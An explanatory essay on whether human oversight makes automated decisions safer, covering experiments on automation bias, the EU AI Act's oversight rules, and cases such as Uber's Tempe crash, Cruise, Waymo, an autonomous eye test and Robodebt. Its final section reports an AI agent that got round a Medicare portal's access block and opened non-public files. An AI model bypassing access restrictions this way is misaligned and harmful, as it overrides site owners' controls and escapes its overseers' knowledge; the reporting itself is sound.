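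The studies also offered different options. Bansak and Paulson offered a human or an algorithm. Wang and colleagues offered AI alone or AI with a human, and job seekers may have thought the combination gave them the advantages of both. The human's authority may also matter. In the hiring experiment the human had the final say, while at Kim's bank an employee saw only doubtful cases. Wang and colleagues suggest this difference in authority as one explanation for the different results. Another explanation they suggest is that their participants compared two systems side by side. People who read a single description may not notice that a human is missing.

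Converting these preferences into points of accuracy may also be misleading. In the court scenario, the performance figures ranged from 10% to 50%. In the loan scenario they ranged only from 0% to 10%, and each percentage point had about four times as much effect on people's choices. Respondents may well have judged each figure relative to the others they saw. If so, a human would seem to be worth more points of accuracy in an experiment with a wide range than in one with a narrow range, even if people cared equally about having a human in both.

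It is harder to tell whether higher stakes make people want a human more. Respondents preferred humans somewhat more for pretrial release than for loans, but that could also be because courts are public institutions and banks are private companies. In the story about Kim, the researchers varied the stakes by making the loan pay for either a house or a holiday. This didn't change how much oversight or a right to contest the decision affected perceived fairness, although participants agreed that the house mattered more. But even a refused mortgage is much less serious than months in jail. Kim could try another bank, and a rejected job applicant can try another employer, but a defendant can't choose another court. None of these experiments asked people who were awaiting trial.

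## Experiments on what human control does to accuracy and use

Job seekers wanted a human involved in hiring even when that person seemed unlikely to correct many mistakes. By contrast, European law requires human oversight for the sake of safety. In the European Commission's text, *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the developer has met the Act's other requirements. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

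Another requirement, in the European Commission's text of *Article 15*, is an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout a system's life, and the instructions for use must state that level. A law passed in July 2026 postponed both duties. They now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026 for AI used in hiring, education or credit assessment, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they apply from August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

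A person who checks an accurate AI system can overrule its right answers as well as correct its wrong ones, so adding human oversight may not make the system safer, even though it sounds safer.

### When a doctor adds errors

Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is wrong at a rate *e*. An overseer corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and mistakenly overrules a share *f* of its right ones. The final error rate is then:

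*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term is the errors she misses and the second is the errors she adds. Here is what happens to a thousand patients if a doctor corrects half of a system's errors and overrules only 3% of its right answers:

| System's error rate | Errors without the doctor | Errors she misses | Errors she adds | Errors with the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 100 | 24 | 124 |
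| 10% | 100 | 50 | 27 | 77 |
| 5% | 50 | 25 | 28.5 | 53.5 |
| 1% | 10 | 5 | 29.7 | 34.7 |

The same doctor cuts a 20% error rate to 12.4% but raises system A's 5% error rate to 5.35%. She is just as careful with A, but out of every 1,000 answers it gives, she has only 50 wrong ones to correct and 950 right ones she could spoil.

Oversight reduces errors only if *c*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*, so a more accurate system needs an overseer with a higher ratio. The ratio must be above 4 for a system that is wrong 20% of the time, above 19 for one that is wrong 5% of the time, and above 99 for one that is wrong 1% of the time. This doctor's ratio is about 17, so she would improve only the first of these systems.

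She can't solve this just by being more suspicious. If she corrected 80% of the errors but also overruled 10% of the right answers, the 20% error rate would fall slightly further, to 12%, but A's would rise to 10.5%. To do better with both systems, she has to tell right answers from wrong ones more accurately.

The formula counts every error equally, which a hospital shouldn't do. If the doctor's 25 corrections were all missed cancers and her 28 or 29 new errors were all unnecessary biopsies, the hospital might well want her despite the higher total. The formula also assumes that A's error rate never changes. If a faulty update made A wrong on 60% of scans for one day, the doctor would cut that to about 31%, a gain of almost 29 percentage points. On an ordinary day she raises the error rate by a third of a point, so she would be worth having if such faulty days came more often than about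 once in 83 days. The hospital might get most of that benefit more cheaply from somebody who watched for sudden failures and could switch A off.

### The appeal of being able to adjust

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) found that people are considerably more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust it, even slightly. Participants predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a maths test, using nine facts about each student. The 288 participants in the first of three studies learned that a statistical model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some had to choose between using the model's predictions unchanged and using only their own. Others could use the model and adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, or overrule it for 10 of the 20 students.

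In the second study, how much people could adjust the model had little effect on whether they used it. In the third, people who could adjust the model were more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe the model was superior.

People who were allowed to adjust the model's forecasts also made better predictions, although Dietvorst and colleagues note that such adjustments often make an algorithm's forecasts worse. Accuracy improved overall because fewer people rejected the model and fell back on their own guesses. For example, the model might be off by 17.5 percentiles on average, people's own guesses by 25, and the adjusted forecasts by 18.5. If permission to adjust raises use of the model from 40% to 75%, the average error falls from 22 percentiles to about 20. An organisation that could require everyone to use the model unchanged would reduce it further, to 17.5.

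Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, removed this advantage in a later experiment that gave the same task to 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students. Participants could choose predictions from the model or from another person, and they knew that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The two sources gave nearly identical predictions for each student. Some participants had to submit the prediction they received, while others could adjust it as much as they liked.

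People who couldn't adjust the model's predictions chose to use it 66% of the time. Being allowed to adjust them raised this by 7 percentage points. It also raised people's confidence in the predictions they submitted from 41 to 48 out of 100, but those predictions were slightly less accurate, with the average error rising from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles.

Sele and Chugunova's participants changed 63% of the predictions, so they weren't just approving whatever they saw. But they were slightly less likely to change the worst quarter of predictions, which were off by at least 26 percentiles. They adjusted 60% of these, compared with 64% of the others. They also made smaller adjustments to the worst predictions, 9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3.

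Participants could earn up to 15 Swiss francs for accurate predictions, so carelessness is probably not the whole explanation. They saw only the facts that the model had used. If a student had no college plans and had taken no advanced courses but did brilliantly on the test, those facts would have misled the participants as well as the model. A doctor who can examine the patient is more likely to notice a program's mistake than one who sees only the scan the program used.

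Even so, participants thought that a human should nearly always monitor algorithms that make important decisions. Their average answer was 75 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). They may not have realised that monitoring could reduce accuracy, or they may have thought it was worth doing anyway. Control had made people more willing to use the algorithm without making it more reliable.

### What wrong advice does to judgement

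Automation bias is the usual explanation when overseers miss errors. Lyell and colleagues found that prescribing errors rose by 56.9% when a support system wrongly warned that a drug was unsuitable for the patient. One possible remedy is to have people reach their own conclusions before they see the machine's.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this remedy in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness testimony in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system also rated it as high or low. Its rating agreed with the testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third. About half the participants saw the AI's rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own verdict. The others gave their own verdict first and then confirmed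 or changed the AI's rating.

In the third case, 66% of those who hadn't yet seen the wrong rating gave the right verdict, compared with 37% of those who had. But the benefit of judging first disappeared once people saw the AI's rating. When they had to confirm or change it, 43% gave the right answer, which was not significantly better than the 34% among those who had seen the rating from the start.

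Only 25 of the 150 participants ended up with the AI's wrong rating. Another 58 gave the right one, so the other 67 must have chosen "medium". The wrong advice mainly harmed accuracy by making people unsure of evidence they could otherwise have read correctly. An employer who checked only how often staff agreed with a system would miss this effect.

The published figures also show that the group that saw the AI's output first was no more accurate overall than the AI alone. The 76 people in this group gave 228 final verdicts. In the third case, 28 of them were right. In the other two cases, 48 were right both times and the remaining 28 were right at most once. At most 152 of the 228 verdicts were therefore right, or two in three. This was the same as the AI's own score, so these overseers corrected no more errors than they added. The comparison is a little harsh because it counts "medium"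 as wrong, and in a real case an uncertain official might look for more evidence.

The second experiment used nine cases with clearer testimony, a finer scale and 260 people from several countries. The AI was wrong in three of the cases. When the testimony pointed to innocence, people who had seen the wrong rating put the probability of guilt at 28 out of 100 on average, compared with 18 among those who hadn't. When it pointed to guilt, the average was 71 among people who had seen the wrong rating and 80 among those who hadn't. Correct ratings made no significant difference. Only about 30% of people corrected all three of the AI's errors, whether or not they had judged the case before seeing its rating.

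Earlier experiments gave more support to judging first. Agudo and colleagues cite one by Green and Chen, in which people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again. They were most accurate when they made a prediction before seeing the algorithm's and could then revise it. In another, Buçinca and colleagues asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. Those who answered first were less misled by wrong advice, but it still had some effect on them. Judging first may help in some tasks, but it isn't dependable protection.

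Another experiment by Green and Chen found that people followed an algorithm more readily when it rated Black defendants as high-risk or white defendants as low-risk. If overseers behave like this, they will correct a larger share of errors for some groups than for others. They could lower the overall error rate and still leave most of the mistakes against Black defendants uncorrected.

### From the laboratory to the office

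Officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to assess whether prisoners are likely to reoffend. They disagree with its rating 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it classifies as high-risk reoffend. Agudo and colleagues contrast this high agreement with the low agreement in their own experiments.

The contrast is weaker than it looks because the experimental figure covers only cases in which the AI was wrong, while the officials' figure covers all cases, including prisoners whom RisCanvi correctly rated as low-risk. The 18% also doesn't cover those low-risk ratings. To know whether the officials are good overseers, we would need to know how often they disagree with RisCanvi when it is wrong and when it is right.

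De-Arteaga and colleagues could make that comparison for the Allegheny child-welfare tool, because a technical fault had made some of its scores wrong. The screeners were less likely to follow a wrong score than a correct one. Unlike the Swiss participants, they had other information, including what the caller had told them. Oversight worked here as lawmakers hope it will, but this doesn't show that the screeners would notice every kind of error, since a score distorted by a fault may clash with a caller's story more obviously than an ordinary misjudgement does.

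### Do people and AI do better together?

Individual experiments can mislead because each covers only one task. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did no better than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the human, and better than the human alone when the human was better than the AI.

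This is a demanding standard. Suppose a doctor working alone is wrong 10% of the time, A alone 5%, and the two together 5.35%. The combination fails the test, but patients do much better than with the doctor alone. A hospital whose doctors now work unaided would be right to welcome the result, while one that already uses A alone would need another reason to add the doctor.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzes the same literature and reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Most of the experiments gave participants little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in studies that told people how their decisions had turned out. Explanations from the AI were associated with better results when people also received this feedback, and with worse results when they didn't. A plausible reason is that people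 who never learn the outcome can judge an explanation only by how convincing it sounds. However, the evidence compares different studies, which may have differed in other ways.

Feedback is also easier to provide in some jobs than in others. A radiologist may learn from a biopsy whether she was right to overrule the program, but a recruiter who rejects an applicant will probably never find out how well that person would have done the job.

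Most of this evidence comes from systems much weaker than today's. Vaccaro and colleagues included studies only up to June 2023, the Swiss experiment used a statistical model, and the AI in the Spanish experiment was fictitious. Better AI could change the results in either direction. As a system makes fewer errors, an overseer has to be better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones to improve on it, and a fluent explanation may make a wrong answer harder to spot. But a system that accurately indicated how likely each answer was to be wrong would make the overseer's job easier.

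### Making the overseer answer for mistakes

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether people check an automated aid more carefully when they have to answer for the result. Participants in the laboratory task could make errors of omission, missing a problem because the aid didn't report it, or errors of commission, following the aid's wrong instruction despite better evidence. They made fewer of these errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

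The result may not carry over to professionals. In an earlier experiment with airline-type cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this may only be because conscientious pilots tend both to feel accountable and to work carefully.

Another common safeguard is to have a second person check the system's output. Under Article 14, nobody may normally act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as live facial recognition, until at least two competent people have separately verified it. An experiment by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that a second person helps, because two people working together were as likely as one to make errors of either omission or commission. Separate checks may work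 better, since neither person can rely on the other, but both might still rely on the machine. The same experiment found that training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission. Article 14 takes a similar approach by requiring developers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias.

The effect of accountability also depends on which errors overseers are held accountable for. Suppose a hospital investigates a doctor whenever she wrongly overrules A but excuses her whenever she wrongly accepts its diagnosis. She would be safest accepting almost everything, and would approve A's errors along with its correct diagnoses. If the hospital instead punished only the errors she failed to catch, she might overrule A too often. Accountability improves accuracy only if she has a reason to avoid both mistakes and some way to tell which one she is about to make.

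### Does oversight legitimise bad systems?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, draws a harsher conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 such policies. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people can't do what these policies require. He argues that the policies therefore give governments a false sense of security about faulty or controversial algorithms and let agencies and suppliers avoid accountability for the harm those algorithms cause.

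Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports any human oversight it proposes. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

The evidence supports the first step well for tasks like the Swiss one, but the Allegheny screeners show that it is too sweeping as a general claim. The second step is a prediction about institutions, and laboratory experiments can lend it only limited support. They show that individuals use an algorithm more readily if they can adjust it, even when their adjustments don't help. Similarly, knowing that an official will sign each decision might lead an agency to buy a system it would otherwise have rejected. But if that system makes better decisions than the agency's current officials, the false reassurance would have done some good.

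In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) accept many of Green's worries but think better-designed oversight can work. They define oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce risk, and judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. By this standard, an official who signs every decision without preventing any harm isn't providing effective oversight, whatever her formal powers.

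They set out five conditions for success, which are easy to illustrate with a radiologist:

- The information she needs to recognise an error is available in time.
- She notices it among everything else on the screen.
- She interprets it correctly.
- She has the authority, skill and willingness to act.
- An effective action is possible in the circumstances.

The first three concern monitoring, and the last two concern intervention. A stop button does not help with the first three. The participants in Switzerland could change any prediction but lacked the information to know which ones needed changing.

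Gaube and colleagues also separate three layers of oversight. A radiologist may correct a single report in real time, developers may look for patterns across many cases and retrain the system, and a compliance officer may enforce legal or contractual duties. In the formula, the radiologist's skill determines *c* and *f*, while the developers try to lower *e*. The developers can see patterns that no single patient's doctor could, and they don't have to judge whether the system is right on each scan. For example, if they discover that A makes most of its errors on images from one old scanner, the hospital can stop using A on those images without anyone having to overrule individual diagnoses.

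People can also limit their oversight to the cases where it is likely to help. Suppose again that A correctly labels the hundred doubtful scans that contain 41 of its 50 errors. If the doctor with *c* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.03 reviews all thousand scans, the number of errors rises from 50 to 53.5. If she reviews only the doubtful hundred, she corrects about 20 of their 41 errors and adds about two. The total then falls to about 31 with a tenth of the work, provided that the labels are right.

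The framework is a plan for oversight that has not yet been shown to work. Gaube and colleagues turned it into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Applying it to hiring revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. It is useful to find such a risk before a system goes into use, but nobody measured whether the template reduced errors.

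They also describe a problem that good design may only postpone, citing evidence of the risk among doctors who perform colonoscopies. People who rely on AI get less practice at the work and may lose the expertise they need to oversee the AI. If a doctor's skill fades while the AI improves, her oversight could start adding errors instead of reducing them, even if the rules stay the same.

### What the law would have to measure

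Whether Article 14 makes systems safer will depend partly on how regulators test for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible methods, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight is effective. Regulators could use a checklist to confirm that the doctor is trained and can override A, but they would have to test her decisions to find out whether she should override it.

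Responsibility for the test is also unclear. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on developers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A developer can warn doctors about over-reliance, but the hospital decides whether they have thirty seconds or ten minutes for each scan. The developer could hardly predict the final error rate without knowing how much time doctors will have.

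The accuracy figure that Article 15 requires covers only the system, not the decisions people make with it. A hospital could truthfully tell patients that A is 95% accurate and that a doctor reviews every result. Many would probably infer that the final diagnosis is right more than 95% of the time, and trust it more. With the doctor in the example, the final diagnosis would be right 94.65% of the time.

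## Systems in use: driverless cars, eye diagnosis, welfare debts and AI agents

An overseer who misses a mistake in an experiment harms nobody, but automated systems in real use have killed a pedestrian, charged hundreds of thousands of people for debts they didn't owe, and broken into a government website. Official inquiries into such cases can establish facts that surveys can't, such as who knew about a fault and what they did about it. The same four questions apply to each case: how reliable the system was, who could intervene, who was held accountable for it, and whether people continued to accept it.

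### The safety driver in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough to stop. But it kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each time it discarded her previous positions, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. Its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk. When the software finally detected an emergency, it waited for a second, a delay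 that engineers had added to prevent needless braking. Uber had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving.

Uber's test cars had driven roughly three million miles by then. At the death rate Kalra and Paddock used for human drivers, the chance of any death over that distance is only about 3%. One crash is still only slight evidence about the cars' death rate. But the reconstruction is strong evidence about their design, since the same software would probably have made the same mistake with the next person who crossed there.

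A television programme was streaming on Vasquez's phone, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down. But Uber had made inattention likely. About five months earlier it had cut the employees in each car from two to one, and managers seldom checked the video that would have shown drivers using their phones.

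The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber reached a settlement with members of Herzberg's family.

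The term "moral crumple zone" comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), and would also fit the operator in the drone case. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Similarly, a person with little control over an automated system may absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly a plane that usually flew itself, using confusing information, and attention afterwards fell largely on their mistakes.

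Elish's idea fits the prosecution better than the crash. Vasquez had a brake pedal and a duty to watch the road, so it was fair to blame her for not watching. But nobody faced charges for the one-second delay, the decision to remove the second employee or the unwatched video. On paper, Uber's car resembled system B, since a named person was responsible for every journey. Prosecutors could therefore charge Vasquez, but her presence in the car had done very little to protect Herzberg.

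Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, and Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020. In surveys by the American Automobile Association (AAA), the share of drivers afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018. The crash in Tempe may explain much of this rise, but a Tesla driver had also died in California that March while using the car's driver-assistance system.

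### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In September 2023 it published an analysis estimating that its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers in a comparable setting. On 2 October a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which braked but ran her over. The taxi stopped, but its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so it then began pulling over to the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet.

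Few human drivers would have moved the car without first finding out where she was. An overall collision rate is very weak evidence of how a driverless car handles such a rare situation.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October on four legal grounds. Three concerned safety: the vehicles weren't safe for public operation, Cruise's conduct made testing an unreasonable risk, and the danger required immediate action. The fourth was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the department, Cruise's staff met officials the day after the accident and showed them video that ended when the taxi first stopped. Officials learned from another agency that the taxi had then moved, asked for the rest of the video, and received it ten days after the meeting.

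Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, largely supported this in January 2024, but found that connection problems had probably kept some officials from seeing all of it. Cruise's employees knew about the dragging but didn't mention it, hoping that officials would see it in the video. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, among other things, but didn't find that employees had set out to deceive them.

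So safety was the larger part of the formal case against Cruise, but it is harder to say whether the department would have suspended the permits over safety alone. It suspended them only after seeing the full video, from which it learned both that the taxi had dragged someone and that Cruise hadn't mentioned it. In August, after a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, the department had asked the company to halve its fleet during the investigation. That milder response, in a case without the same dispute over disclosure, suggests that the dispute may have contributed to the suspension, though the earlier accident was also less disturbing.

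The later federal penalties were for Cruise's reporting. In September 2024 the company agreed to pay $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, for incomplete crash reports, and in November it admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Its chief executive had resigned within weeks of the suspension, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. Unlike in Tempe, there was no driver to take the blame, and the company and its executives bore the consequences.

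### Waymo's record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, also runs driverless taxis and has by far the best published record. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. Injury crashes at junctions were 96% less common. Waymo's own figures to September 2025 cover 127 million miles and show about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

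Waymo employees did the peer-reviewed analysis, so readers might worry about how they chose the human benchmark. But American companies have to report crashes of self-driving cars to NHTSA, which publishes the reports, so outsiders can check part of the calculation. Insurance claims support the same conclusion. In a 2024 study of 25.3 million miles, researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found two injury claims, compared with the roughly 26 that human drivers would have had.

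127 million miles is too short a distance to draw conclusions about deaths. Kalra and Paddock would require 275 million miles, more than twice as many, even if there had been no deaths. At the average American rate, 127 million miles would lead to about 1.4 deaths, with a one-in-four chance of none. Somebody would also have to decide which deaths to count. In January 2025, for example, a person died when a speeding car hit a line of stationary vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and few people would call that a failure of Waymo's software.

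The most awkward evidence against Waymo is that its cars illegally passed school buses that had stopped for children. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted at least 19 such violations in the second half of 2025, including some after Waymo had changed the software. Waymo recalled the software in December, and the NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026. The same month, a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA began to investigate that too. These failures are compatible with an excellent average safety record, but they show why a parent in Austin might want more than a good average before trusting the cars.

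A Waymo passenger can't correct the car as Vasquez could have corrected Uber's. When the software has low confidence about what to do, it sends questions to remote staff, but Waymo says that the software does the driving. Lawmakers were slow to decide who should answer for its mistakes. In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo make an illegal turn but couldn't issue a ticket because there was no driver. Since July 2026 a California law has let officers issue a notice to the manufacturer, which has to pass it on to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice isn't a fine, but it gives the regulator a specific incident to ask about.

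Public opinion of Waymo is divided. In early 2026 it provided more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas. But New York's governor withdrew a plan to allow driverless taxis outside New York City in February because the legislature didn't support it, and in AAA's 2025 survey only 13% of American drivers said they would trust a self-driving car enough to ride in one. In San Francisco, polls by the advocacy group GrowSF found that support for driverless taxis rose from 44% in 2023 to 67% in 2025. Residents' growing familiarity with Waymo's taxis, the company's good record and the departure of Cruise, a worse competitor, could each explain the rise.

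### An eye test that no specialist checks

Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy that can eventually cause blindness, and many patients never have the yearly examination that would detect it in time. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to look for the disease in photographs taken at an ordinary doctor's surgery. The software decides whether to refer the patient, and no eye specialist has to look at the images first.

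Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested it at ten primary-care sites in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. A specialist reading centre established who really had more than mild retinopathy. These are the results for the 819 patients whose cases they could fully analyse:

| Software's result | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Refer to a specialist | 173 | 65 |
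| Test again in a year | 25 | 556 |

The software found 87% of the patients with the disease and correctly cleared 90% of those without it (91% after a correction for how the researchers had recruited patients). Both results beat the thresholds the researchers had set beforehand, which were 85% and 82.5%. Its overall accuracy was 89%, but it would have been 76% for a program that declared everybody healthy. The 65 false alarms led to specialist examinations that those patients were supposed to have anyway. The 25 missed cases matter more, because a patient might well put off seeing a specialist after hearing that nothing was wrong.

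No specialist reviews the result, so someone else has to answer for these misses. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind the software, has said that it accepts liability for the system's diagnostic errors and carries malpractice insurance. In *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* (2020), Abràmoff, Tobey and Char put the principle more carefully, saying that the creator should assume liability for harm caused by the output when a clinic uses the product properly and for its approved purpose. The American Medical Association adopted a similar policy in 2019.

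The qualification could matter in court. The approval covers adults with diabetes not already diagnosed with retinopathy, and it requires the clinic to use a particular camera. If a nurse tests a patient outside these limits, or a doctor forgets to send the referral, the company could reasonably say that the mistake wasn't its own. The patient would then have to establish who was at fault, which is the problem of many hands again. But if the software misreads a good photograph of an eligible patient, the company has agreed in advance to take responsibility.

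This comes close to what the hospital could offer with system A, since an organisation answers for the errors and nobody approves each diagnosis. It is a counterexample to the claim that accountability requires a person to sign every decision. But it doesn't show that the company's promise makes the arrangement acceptable, because the FDA authorised the software based on its performance, and patients may never have heard of the promise.

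The limited evidence on why patients accept AI eye examinations points to convenience. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes either to this kind of AI examination at their clinic or to the usual referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed the examination within six months, compared with 22% of the referral group. The AI group had the examination during a visit they were already making, so the result is little evidence of whether they trusted it. Clinics have adopted such systems slowly. In 2023, Wu and colleagues searched a large database of American insurance claims and found only about 15,000 for AI eye examinations, although tens of millions of Americans have diabetes.

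### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used an unsound method, and nobody was willing to answer for it. Its central calculation divided a person's annual income by 26 to estimate their fortnightly income, so it wasn't artificial intelligence in any modern sense. But it is one of the best-documented failures of automated government, because a Royal Commission under the former judge Catherine Holmes examined ministers, officials and documents, and published its report in July 2023.

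Australians on benefits had to report their income every fortnight, while the tax office held only annual figures. From 2015 the government compared the two. If they didn't match, and the recipient couldn't or didn't explain why, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated what the person should have received.

Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income for the 13 fortnights in which she received benefits. Her annual income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight, so the system would treat her as having earned $1,000 in each of those 13 fortnights. If benefits fell by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above $100, the system would conclude that she had received $450 too much each time and bill her for $5,850, although she owed nothing. Averaging is accurate only for people with steady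 incomes, which people who move between casual jobs and benefits are the least likely to have.

Compliance officers had previously investigated discrepancies themselves, handling about 20,000 cases a year, and could ask employers for pay records. At the new scheme's height, the department sent about 20,000 letters a week, and recipients had to find payslips that might be several years old. Some never received the letters. Removing the human checks made the scheme cheap and large, but it also removed the people best placed to notice that the debts were wrong.

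Officials were warned as early as 2014, when lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging didn't comply with social security law. The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention the problem. The Commission found that Scott Morrison, then the minister responsible, had allowed Cabinet to be misled, which he rejects. From 2017 members of an administrative tribunal ruled against debts that rested on averaging. The department accepted these rulings in individual cases without appealing, which avoided a public precedent, and kept using the method on everyone else. In 2018 an outside law firm sent draft advice that the method was unlawful, but the department never had it finalised.

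The government did not stop averaging until November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. It had wrongly claimed at least $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected $751 million of it. The Commission heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts. Holmes called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

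Some accountability followed, but for most victims it came years after they had needed somebody to look at their payslips. The government repaid the money and agreed to $112 million in compensation, then to a further $475 million in September 2025. In 2024, a Public Service Commission inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct 97 times between them.

Both sides of the dispute about trust can cite this case in their favour. A reliabilist can point out that the department could have found the fault in a week by testing averaging on a few hundred old cases for which it already had payslips. Someone who puts accountability first can reply that officials already had evidence, in legal advice and tribunal rulings, and that they ignored those and would have ignored a test result too.

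The three failures also depended on one another. Automated letters would have done much less harm if the method had been correct. Officers checking each case would have caught many of the false debts, though perhaps not all, since an officer can approve whatever the screen shows. If the 2014 advice had reached Cabinet, the scheme might never have started. Because all three failures happened together, nobody can work out from Robodebt how many of the false debts each one caused.

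### The agent on the Medicare portal

Services Australia, the agency that ran Robodebt under an earlier name, also runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. In June 2026 Services Australia was itself the victim when an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, a foreign company, opened non-public files on the Medicare statistics portal.

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent was researching public spending on medicine. When the portal blocked access to some of the information, the agent found a way around the restriction. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but that the company had found no evidence of access to patients' records. The deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

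How the news travelled is clearer than in most such incidents, because the government had to table almost 100 pages of emails and messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the sequence in Australian time:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
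| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Cybersecurity staff notice the email during a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |

OpenAI therefore took almost eight weeks to discover what its agent had done and another four to tell anyone outside the company. Government officials then took nine days to tell the prime minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and complained about OpenAI's delay. He also wanted to know why government systems hadn't detected the intrusion, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports.

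The agent's reliability is hard to judge. OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, so break-ins may be extremely rare per run. But if one run in ten million led to a break-in, a billion runs would produce a hundred. By October the company had notified more than 100 organisations about incidents in which its agents had acted in unintended ways. The agent was also an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products, so its behaviour is poor evidence of how those products behave.

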